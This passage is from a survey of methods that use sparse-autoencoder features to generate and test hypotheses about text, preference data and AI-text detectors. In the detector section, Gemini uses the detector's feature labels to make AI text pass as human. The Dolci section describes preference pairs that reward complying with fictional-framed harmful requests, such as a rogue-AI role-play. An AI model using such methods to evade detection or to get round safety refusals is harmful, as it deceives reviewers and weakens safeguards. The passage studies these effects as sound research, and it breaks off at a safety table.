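where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the outcomes of $N$ texts and $Z$ is their document-by-feature matrix. Step 4 no longer uses the SAE. It tests the hypothesis in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", as another researcher could do without access to the features.

The researchers first tested whether the method could recover known topics. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if the articles belonged to any of the five most common topics. The concepts the method recovered matched the true topics with a mean F1 of 0.58, against 0.48 for the topic model BERTopic and 0.15 for two methods that rely more heavily on a language model. One concept, episodes of *The Simpsons*, was exactly right. Another, "a New York State Route", was too narrow, because the true topic covered roads throughout the northeastern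 United States. On congressional bills, the method scored only slightly higher than BERTopic, 0.67 to 0.65.

They then generated 20 hypotheses for each of three real datasets. The table gives the number that passed the test on held-out texts.

| Data and outcome | Held-out items | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines: which of two got more clicks | 4,400 pairs | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
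| Yelp restaurant reviews: stars | 10,000 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches in Congress, 2005–07: party | 12,000 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Both run a language model on every training text, so the researchers gave them at most 20,000 texts. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs used all 114,000 training passages and finished in 18 minutes for $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70.

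A concept can pass the test even if it hardly separates the groups on its own, because the regression evaluates each hypothesis with the other 19 held fixed. "Discusses economic growth" passed as a sign of a Republican speech, yet the share of Republican speeches was only 0.01 higher among speeches with the concept than among those without it. Hypotheses can also predict an outcome without giving much insight into it. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restate the rating.

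For the speeches, the hypotheses can also be compared with 300 two- and three-word phrases that economists had earlier published as markers of a speaker's party. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still predicted party after controlling for the phrase counts. Readers have to guess why the phrase "oil companies" marks Democrats, but the matching hypothesis, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", gives the reason.

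### A bad feature or a bad label

A hypothesis can fail because the feature has no link to the outcome, or because the label misdescribes a feature that does. Movva and colleagues separate the two with a short piece of mathematics. Let $Z=1$ if the feature fires on a text, $\hat Z=1$ if the text has the concept in the label, and $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score measures how far the average outcome differs with and without the feature:

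$$S(Z)=\big|\,E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

$S(\hat Z)$ is the same quantity for the named concept. The two scores can't differ by more than a limit that depends on the label's precision and recall:

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\big)}$$

Suppose a feature fires in 5% of speeches and has a separation score of 0.30. If its label has a precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so the named concept must score at least 0.19. If precision and recall are 0.7, the right-hand side is about 0.32, and the named concept may not separate the parties at all. Most published labels are closer to the second case, and the largest separation for any significant headline hypothesis was 0.26. The inequality is therefore a reason to want good labels, but it seldom guarantees that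 a particular hypothesis will work.

An experiment on the Yelp reviews shows that a bad label can turn a predictive feature into a weak hypothesis. The researchers had GPT-4o write ten labels for each of 20 predictive features and compared the best-scoring label with the worst. For one feature, the best label was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst label described a restaurant's attempt to respond to a complaint, and it explained 0.3%, which was not significant. The best-scoring label gave the more predictive hypothesis for 17 of the 20 features.

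Comparing predictions at each stage shows where a survey loses information. On headlines, the largest loss (0.08 in AUC) came when SAE features replaced the embeddings, so the features lacked some of the predictive information in the embeddings. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from. On Yelp, the main loss came when labels replaced features. On the speeches, it came from keeping only 20 features, which suggests that other features were also predictive.

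### Ten thousand tests

When a feature has no link to an outcome, a test at the 5% level will still report one 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 10,000 such features should therefore expect about 500 false findings. Most findings can still be false when some links are real. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* gives an example in which an experimental treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts, and the tests detect all 100. The tests also flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so 83% of the 595 findings are false, and the researcher cannot tell from the list which ones they are.

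The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, a finding needs a p-value below 0.000005, which a real but moderate effect in a few hundred texts won't reach. HypotheSAEs tests only 20 hypotheses on the held-out texts, so its threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The held-out texts also protect against data snooping, which means using the same texts to find a hypothesis and to confirm it. Suppose 10,000 features each fire independently in half of 1,000 texts, and the texts are split at random into two groups of 500. The largest difference in frequency between the groups will typically be about 12 percentage points. A researcher who tests that feature on the same texts will get a p-value of around 0.0001. In new texts split at random, the expected difference for that feature is zero.

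Jiang and colleagues' comparison of chatbots ran this risk because the judge checked most hypotheses on the same replies that had suggested them. The largest gaps are far too big to be chance differences picked out by selection, but the smallest could easily be. Their test with newly written role-play prompts avoided the problem.

Splitting the data works only if the two parts are separate. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure no headline appeared in both parts. They also kept passages from the same speech in the same part. A researcher can also snoop without reusing texts, by trying several SAEs, layers or thresholds and reporting the one with the most interesting results.

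### Carlson's guarantees

A study with only a few hundred texts has few to spare for holding out. In his framework for such studies (latest version November 2026), the economist Jacob Carlson takes the features from an SAE trained on other data. These features supply the candidate concepts, so he can use all the study's texts in the test except those set aside for checking labels.

Carlson reduces each feature to 1 if it fires on any token of a text and 0 if it doesn't, because researchers don't yet understand well what its strength measures. He then tests one hypothesis per feature. In an experiment where chance decides who receives a treatment, the quantity for feature $j$ is

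$$\theta_j=P(\text{feature } j \text{ fires}\mid\text{treated})-P(\text{feature } j \text{ fires}\mid\text{control})$$

and the null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that $\theta_j=0$. He doesn't first filter the features by how well they predict the treatment, as HypotheSAEs would, since a filter could remove a feature that the treatment affects strongly but that says little about who was treated.

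The tests can come with either of two guarantees. The first limits the number of false findings. For a chosen $k$ and level $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ false rejections})\le\alpha$$

If researchers repeated the same study many times with $k=5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, at most 5% of the repeats would produce five or more false findings. With $k=1$, at most 5% would produce any false findings, so the rule is stricter and detects fewer links. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't mean that each finding is 95% likely to be true.

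The second guarantee limits the share of findings that are false, and statisticians call it control of the false discovery exceedance:

$$P(\text{share of false findings}>\gamma)\le\alpha$$

Controlling the better-known false discovery rate limits only the average share of false links across studies. A method with an average of 10% could produce error-free lists in most studies and lists made up mostly of errors in a few, so someone who runs only one study could get one of the bad lists.

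Carlson derives the second guarantee from the first. A list of $R$ findings that passes the first test has at most $k-1$ false ones, except in 5% of studies. The researcher can then add the next $q$ strongest features, and even if all of them are false, the share of errors is at most

$$\frac{k-1+q}{R+q}$$

With 162 findings and $k=5$, a researcher could add 13 more and keep the share of errors below 10%. Even if all 13 were wrong, they and the four possible errors in the original list would make up 17 of 175 findings, or 9.7%. With only 17 findings, the four possible errors would make up 24% of the list, so the procedure cannot guarantee a share below 10% and returns no findings.

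To set the threshold for a finding, the method estimates how large the differences would be by chance. It multiplies each text's deviations from the average on all features by one random number drawn from a normal distribution, then adds up the results over all texts to get one simulated set of chance differences. Features that tend to fire in the same texts stay correlated in the simulation because they share the same random number for each text. The method repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that the $k$-th largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. If at least $k$ features pass, the method uses them to recompute the threshold for the rest, and more features may then pass.

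The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The texts are independent draws from the population of interest. Ten replies from the same person would violate this.
- Nobody used these texts to build or choose the features.
- Each tested feature varies, so that it neither fires in every text nor stays silent in all of them.
- $k$ is small.
- The sample is large compared with a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

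The last condition allows far more features than texts, but it requires $\log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero as the sample grows indefinitely, where $n$ is the number of texts and $p$ the number of features. With 758 texts and 5,420 features, the value is about 1,080, so the theorem alone provides little support for samples of this size. Carlson's simulations with realistic SAE data provide better support, since the error rate stayed within the limit in all but the smallest samples.

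Researchers can also run a placebo test on their own data by randomly assigning the texts to a fake treatment and applying the whole procedure. Any findings must be false, so a long list of them shows that the chosen $k$ is too large for the guarantee to hold.

### Three economics studies revisited

Carlson reanalysed four experiments from three published studies. He used the temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues on a Gemma model.

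| Experiment | Texts | Features | Findings, $k=1$ | Findings, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Inflation: a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Reasons for joining a campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

The counts are of features, and several features can respond to much the same thing, so 162 findings are not 162 separate discoveries.

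In the first experiment, Peter Andre and colleagues showed some US households an account in which an expert attributed the inflation of 2021 and 2022 to demand that had built up during the pandemic. The next day they asked all participants to explain inflation in their own words. They coded the answers by hand for 16 possible causes. Mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points among those shown the account, and mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9 points.

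The features reproduced the first result, with one for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rising by nearly the same amount. For the second, no feature specific to energy fell significantly, but many features for the war in Ukraine and for international actors did. Carlson suggests that the expert's account turned people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. That reading is plausible, but mentions of energy may also have fallen, with the drop spread over several features that each changed too little to be significant.

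The reanalysis also found increases in words about greed and in phrases about Joe Biden taking office, which the original study had not reported as effects. Carlson calls this "narrative amplification", meaning that a story about the American economy may have strengthened domestic explanations that people already held. The tests support the individual increases, but Carlson's explanation of what connects them is an interpretation that a new experiment would have to test.

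In the second experiment, participants read a news article of their choice about either inflation or tourist attractions in Miami. With $k=1$, none of the three findings had a label that passed the quality check. With $k=5$, the features reproduced the original increases in talk of supply and demand and showed another in talk of labor shortages.

The answers that produced the *Washington Post* label came from the campaign experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. In it, a tweet indicated that a person had joined a campaign against defunding the police either before or after reading an article in the campaign's favor. The original analysis ranked phrases of up to three words and concluded that people in the "after" group wrote more about the article. The five findings at $k=1$ support this conclusion, with increases of 9 to 15 percentage points. At $k=5$, features for academic credentials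 and for being persuaded by arguments also appeared, with increases of about 10 and 7 points. Bursztyn and colleagues had tested both ideas in separate experiments. The features support the same ideas at much lower cost, but people mentioning an author's credentials doesn't show that the credentials made the dissent acceptable.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. Those with access finished 40% faster, and their work received 18% higher grades. In the emails written by managers and human resources staff, access to ChatGPT made the phrase "I hope this email finds you well" and language of reassurance and collaboration more common. It also reduced the use of exclamation marks and informal uses of words like "so" and "get".

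These are effects of ChatGPT on the emails, and they may or may not explain the better grades. If ChatGPT's emails were longer, length could also explain some of the effects, although cutting the texts off at 1,500 characters limits this problem. The large-sample guarantee is also least secure in this experiment because it has only 138 emails.

### From prediction to cause

A result such as "surprise increases clicks" combines three claims, and the evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

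| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the outcome | Headlines on which the feature fires get more clicks | New texts, or a correction for the number of features tested |
| The named concept predicts it | Headlines that mention surprise get more clicks | A direct check of the texts for the concept |
| The concept causes it | Adding surprise to a headline brings more clicks | Texts that differ in the concept and in nothing else that matters |

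Carlson's guarantees cover the first claim. They apply to a feature, such as feature 1174, but not to the wording of its label, which he scores separately. The held-out test in HypotheSAEs addresses the second claim, though the judge model's mistakes can affect the result.

The causal claims in the economics studies are about how a treatment affects text. Who saw the expert's account was random, so the account caused the average difference in what people wrote. For headlines, the text is the supposed cause, which is harder to establish. Upworthy showed its headlines to visitors at random, so it is reasonable to say that one headline got more clicks than another. But the headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or promise a video, and Upworthy didn't randomise those properties separately.

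The risk is greater without randomisation. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was among the strongest signs of a Republican speech in the Congress data. Republicans held the majority in both chambers, and the majority handles much of the routine business, so the phrase probably reflects control of the chamber more than Republican views. A researcher can reduce such problems by comparing speeches of the same type or on the same subject. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* builds such comparisons into feature selection, which can use any statistical model and so can account for other known facts about each text. These comparisons can also reveal links that a pooled analysis hides. If a concept is associated with Republicans in defense debates and with Democrats in tax debates, the two associations may cancel out when all the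 speeches are pooled.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the third claim requires. Texts with and without the concept must be alike in everything else that affects the outcome, or the researcher must be able to adjust for the differences. For every combination of values of the variables adjusted for, there must be texts both with and without the concept, a condition known as overlap. Whether one text contains the concept must also not affect the response to another text.

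Their proposal is to create the texts. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know what makes a comment at a city council meeting seem civil. The researcher finds features that predict civility scores, then has a language model write comments while strengthening one feature inside the model:

$$z'_\phi=z_\phi+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{a}\|_2$$

Here $z_\phi$ is the activation of feature $\phi$, $\|\mathbf{a}\|_2$ is the length of the model's activation vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. People would then rate randomly assigned comments written at different strengths.

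This step, called steering, rarely changes only one thing. Steering a gratitude feature, for example, might also make comments longer. Comparing comments with similar embeddings doesn't solve this, because an embedding also encodes how grateful a comment is. Comments with the same embedding would be equally grateful, leaving no difference in gratitude to study. In the researchers' tests, full embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text belonged to the strongly or the weakly steered group.

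Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the treatment from the embedding first. They predict each dimension $x_j$ from the treatment $T$ and keep the remainder, $\tilde x_j=x_j-\hat x_j(T)$. They prove that the error in the estimated effect is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the two groups still differ in other ways after the adjustment, and $L$ measures how strongly those other properties affect the outcome.

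They tested this on 607,500 generated texts, using simulated outcomes with a true effect of 5. Adjusting for the remainders gave much smaller errors than adjusting for full embeddings. However, this test favors the method because the researchers built the simulated outcomes from the same remainders, and the method could do worse with human readers. If strengthening gratitude also makes comments longer on average, subtracting everything the treatment predicts also removes the average difference in length, so adjusting for what is left can't correct for it. The bound accounts for this because $\delta$ would be large, but a researcher can't measure $\delta$ directly. Checking the generated texts for changes in length, tone and subject would reveal at least the most obvious problems.

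### Auditing a detector feature by feature

The difference between predicting and causing matters to a student or peer reviewer who is accused of using AI because of a detector's output. Dugan and colleagues' detector of AI-written text, published in October 2026, classifies a text by adding up the weighted activations of labeled features, so a person can inspect each one. They ran texts through the small model Gemma 2 2B, took features from four layers and kept only those with high-scoring labels. The table compares their detector with one made by training Gemma on the task and one based on counts of grammar and punctuation.

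| Detector | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources | AI texts caught with 5% false alarms, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation | 77.9% | 72.0% | 33.6% |
| Trained Gemma | 98.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% |
| Labeled features of the trained Gemma | 96.8% | 75.4% | 49.1% |
| Labeled features of the ordinary Gemma | 91.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |

The trained model was the most accurate on texts like those it had learned from, but much less accurate on others. Features taken from it had the same weakness. Features of the ordinary model, from SAEs adapted to the texts, were somewhat less accurate on familiar sources but generalized far better to new ones. A detector using these features would still wrongly flag one human text in 20 at the setting in the last column.

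To audit a feature, the researchers had Gemini rewrite a document to remove only the property named in the label, then measured how much the detector's verdict changed. Because this experiment changes the text itself, it can show whether the named property causes the verdict. For the detector in the last row, the size of the change correlated moderately with the feature's calculated importance on general texts (a rank correlation of 0.54) and strongly on academic peer reviews (0.80). The rewriting also affected other features, which on general texts shifted by more than a third as much as the intended one.

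They also gave Gemini the full list of features behind a verdict and asked it to remove the signs of AI. After three rounds, between 60% and 100% of AI-written documents passed as human, depending on the detector and dataset. Simply asking for the text to sound human worked at most 8.7% of the time. The labels evidently describe what the detectors respond to, so they would be just as useful for evading a detector.

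Every detector the researchers trained was almost perfect on the peer reviews, which made them suspect that the data contained accidental clues. The strongest features of the trained Gemma point to some possible clues. The table gives the number of human-written and AI-written reviews in which each feature fires.

| Label (shortened) | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
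| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" as a pointer to another place | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

Double colons and square brackets predict AI authorship very well in this dataset, but they may come from the layout that two models used for these reviews. Other researchers have recommended removing all formatting features from such classifiers. Dugan and colleagues disagree. They argue that a formatting habit is legitimate evidence if a model shows it everywhere, and they would let the detector's operator decide case by case. Using the word "thorough" is a real habit of the AI reviews, but thousands of human reviewers used it too.

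An auditor also has to allow for labels that are too broad. A feature might fire on "Tom" only after "Hello", but if the test texts never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the label "the name Tom" still gets a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels for word patterns into exact search rules, then compared the matches with where the features fired. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A reviewer's text may match such a label without triggering the feature, so the auditor should check where the feature fired in that text before relying on the label as a reason.

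## What do features reveal about preference data before a model is trained on it?

In a preference dataset, someone has compared two replies to the same prompt and marked one as better. Developers train chatbots on hundreds of thousands of these pairs. Each pair records which reply won but not why. If the winning replies tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can pick up those traits too. A feature survey of the pairs can reveal such traits before training, while developers can still change the data.

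### How a model learns from pairs of replies

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which Tülu 3 learned to write "I hope it is correct". In the older version, developers train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it minimises

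$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

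Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about the best possible outcome of such training. If $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply, the ideal model is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

They then treat $r$ as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, so each concept multiplies the probability of the replies that have it. Suppose 20% of a model's replies use bold type, and the data make bold type worth one unit of $r/\beta$. The odds of bold type rise by a factor of about 2.7, so its share goes from 20% to about 40%. The sum assumes that the concepts are independent, but real ones often aren't. For example, bold type tends to come with headings and tables.

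Training on preference data can reward a trait even if it wasn't the reason for anyone's choice. If annotators pick accurate replies, and accurate replies happen to contain more bullet points, the loss rewards bullet points as well. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own results. They are correlations, but a developer can still use them to anticipate what a model may learn.

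### WIMHF and the difference between two replies

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF, takes its name from the paper's title. It has three steps:

1. Turn both replies into dense embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a small SAE on the differences.
2. Have a language model label each feature, and keep only features whose labels pass a check.
3. Estimate how well each remaining feature predicts the choice, with the difference in length held fixed.

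Unlike an ordinary SAE, this one lets its features take negative values. A positive value means that the first reply has more of a property, and a negative value means that the second does. When the researchers used an ordinary SAE, they got redundant pairs of features, one for each reply. Their SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair of replies. Larger SAEs had redundant features and hardly improved the predictions. The researchers trained a new SAE for each dataset and left out the prompts because including them did not help predict the choice.

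The labelling works much as in HypotheSAEs, but with pairs. GPT-5 reads five pairs for which the feature has strong values and describes how the two replies differ. The researchers keep the best of five attempts. To score an attempt, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and chooses which reply in each better fits the description. The researchers drop the feature if these choices don't correlate significantly with its values after a Bonferroni correction. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so the check removes useless labels but can miss imprecise ones.

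The third step is a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$P(\text{first reply wins})=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Without $\ell$, any property common in long replies would seem popular wherever people prefer long replies. To make $\beta_j$ easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a reply with the property is predicted to win than a reply of equal length without it.

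The first two steps don't use the choices. They show which preferences a dataset could measure, since annotators can't show a preference about emojis if both replies always have them. A developer can run them before paying anyone to compare replies. In PRISM, for example, the replies come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values. Those replies differ more in content, such as luxury or budget travel tips, even though both projects asked people for the same kind of conversation.

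### How much of people's choices 32 features explain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. LMArena comes from a public website where users compare chatbots, and in the Reddit set, the comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred response. The others are Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tülu 3. The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the results concern taste and judgment.

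A regression on the sparse features predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, averaged over the datasets, and 84% of the gain from the full embeddings. Most of the loss therefore occurs before the SAE is applied, because the embeddings lack information that the reward model can use.

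Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained why they preferred a reply. An LLM judge compared these reasons with the labels of the four features active for the pair of replies. At least one label matched in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is well beyond chance, but the 33.3% shows how easily a short, vague reason can match one of four labels. Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 predictive features by majority vote. They found all 47 clear and 41 useful for understanding what people prefer.

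An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model read individual pairs and propose principles behind the choices. Movva and colleagues compared it with WIMHF on five datasets, taking ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI and ten features from WIMHF for each dataset. In separate regressions, 43 of the 50 WIMHF features significantly predicted the choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. In a combined regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each method had found something the other missed. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

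### Datasets that disagree about refusals

The table gives some of the preferences that WIMHF found, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Property of a reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
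| PRISM | Asserts firm opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred replies that refused dangerous requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals more strongly than against almost anything else. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, which often lost to replies that supplied the unsafe content. LMArena users also disliked replies that avoided sexual descriptions, and this held after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

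Each dataset has its own SAE, so the researchers compared datasets by choosing properties general enough to occur in several of them and having an LLM judge check for these in 10,000 pairs from each. Jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, which may cancel out opposing preferences or leave the model with the one that has more examples.

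The sustainability result shows the risk of taking a feature at face value. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described their politics as center or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, the replies brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even when the user cares about it.

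### Reversing a thousand labels

Developers can also use the refusal feature to find which pairs to change. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the LMArena pairs with the strongest values for this feature, so that the refusal won, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, where it must pick the best reply. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on the safety questions.

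The reward model trained on the original labels was right 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to favor unsafe replies. After the researchers reversed 1,000 labels, it was right 46.2% of the time, with no clear loss on other subjects such as math. Only the labels changed, so they caused the difference. However, the experiment tested only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. Once someone knew that refusals were the problem, a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might also have found many of the same pairs.

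The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. Recalculating the ratings with reversed labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Some preferences, such as layout, are better left to the user. In Community Alignment, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's layout preference from up to 16 of their conversations raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by about 0.01. The gain is small, but layout is harmless to personalise, and a developer can leave political preferences out.

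### Reading the data through the model that will learn from it

WIMHF shows what people chose, but not how much of it a particular model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tried to predict that. They used the model they were about to train as the reader model, because they expected training to strengthen or weaken concepts the model already represents. In their main experiments, this was Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with an SAE of about 65,000 features. They used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that was used to train the Olmo 3 models.

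A dictionary of that size can split one behavior, such as refusing, into dozens of narrow features, so the researchers grouped features that tend to fire in the same texts. This gave 814 feature clusters. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics, based on how often each cluster fired in the two replies combined, regardless of which reply had won. If they had sorted the pairs by the difference between winners and losers, a later test for that difference would only have reflected the sorting.

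The test then compares the two sides. A feature counts as present in a reply if it fires on more than 1% of the reply's tokens. For pair $i$ and a cluster $R$ of features, the score is

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{g\text{ present in chosen}\}-\mathbf{1}\{g\text{ present in rejected}\}\Big)$$

and the result for a topic $B$ is the average score inside the topic minus the average outside it:

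$$\Delta=\bar u_{\text{inside }B}-\bar u_{\text{outside }B}$$

In a hypothetical example, a cluster contains ten refusal features, and a preference pair contains two replies to a question about weapons. If two of the features are present in the chosen reply and seven in the rejected one, the pair scores $(2-7)/10=-0.5$. If the average score is −0.40 over 400 pairs on this topic and +0.05 elsewhere, then $\Delta$ is $-0.40-0.05=-0.45$, so the labels disfavor refusals on this topic far more than in the rest of the data. Subtracting the outside average removes any bias shared by the whole dataset, such as one caused by longer chosen replies.

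Bhalla and colleagues also ran an analysis that starts from prompts rather than replies. They grouped features that fire on the same prompts, picked the prompts where a group was strongest, and compared the chosen and rejected replies to those prompts. This method can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, which a single count of refusals can't do. But many of these prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data.

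### How to read the Dolci viewer

Goodfire put the results online in a viewer with two UMAP maps, one of the data and one of the features. Clicking on a point brings up examples and the following measures:

- $\Delta$ shows which side has more of the feature cluster. A positive value means the chosen side.
- The effect size $d$ is $\Delta$ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The viewer describes values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large.
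- $z$ is $\Delta$ divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of pairs.
- A badge shows whether a feature cluster tends to fire on the chosen side, the rejected side, both or neither. It uses a 95% confidence interval, to avoid claiming too much from a few prompts.
- A tick or cross shows whether $\Delta$ has the same sign in both halves of the dataset.

If the scores in the weapons example have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ is −0.9 and $z$ is −18. A topic with 2,000 pairs and a $\Delta$ of only 0.05 would have an impressive-looking $z$ of about 4.5 but a trivial $d$ of 0.1. The viewer displays a warning that $z$ is only for ranking and shouldn't be converted to a p-value. Pairs that share a topic or a template aren't independent, which exaggerates $z$.

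The split-half check compares odd-numbered rows with even-numbered ones. It is easy to pass, because an effect that is pure noise will have the same sign in both halves half the time. 814 feature clusters and 512 topics give more than 400,000 combinations, so many chance effects would pass this check alone. The paper's default ranking is stricter, since it orders combinations by the smaller of the two half-effects and leaves out small clusters. Near-copies of one prompt can also fall in both halves and make a quirk of that prompt look like a stable pattern. This may not matter much here, because the model will train on all the copies.

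### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after this training, and measured how much more or less each feature cluster fired in the later replies. They then compared these shifts with the differences between chosen and rejected replies they had already measured in the data. The predicted shifts accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual ones ($R^2 = 0.9$). For predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, the $R^2$ was 0.58.

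This is a strong result, and few surveys of training data test their findings by training a model. But the 0.9 is for predicting the activity of feature clusters on prompts from the training data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the post that announced the research on June 11, 2026, makes the broader claim that the method predicts which behaviors training will amplify or suppress. To get from a cluster to a behavior, a language model has to label the cluster, and a person has to read the examples and think of a test. The 0.9 does not measure how often these steps lead to a correct prediction.

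It also isn't clear how much of the 0.9 depends on using features from the model being trained. DPO pushes a model towards the chosen replies, so almost any reasonable measure of how they differ from the rejected ones should predict some of the change. Goodfire argues that features measure what the model will learn, whereas another language model reading the data has to guess. Comparing the results with those from a different model's features, or from WIMHF, would test that argument, but the paper doesn't do this.

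### Weaker safeguards

The survey of Dolci found pairs in which the chosen reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The researchers ran standard safety tests on four models before and after DPO, three trained on Dolci and the largest on the Tülu 3 preference data. Each table cell gives the share of harmful replies, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

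| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7%, 89% | 21.7%, 99% | 15.6%, 96% | 4.0%, 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0%, 90% | 13.2%, 98% | 5.8%, 93% | 1.4%, 80% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0%, 90% | 14.3%, 100% | 5.1%, 98% | 3.4%, 96% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4%, 88% | 19.7%, 98% | 5.0%, 94% | 0.3%, 86% |

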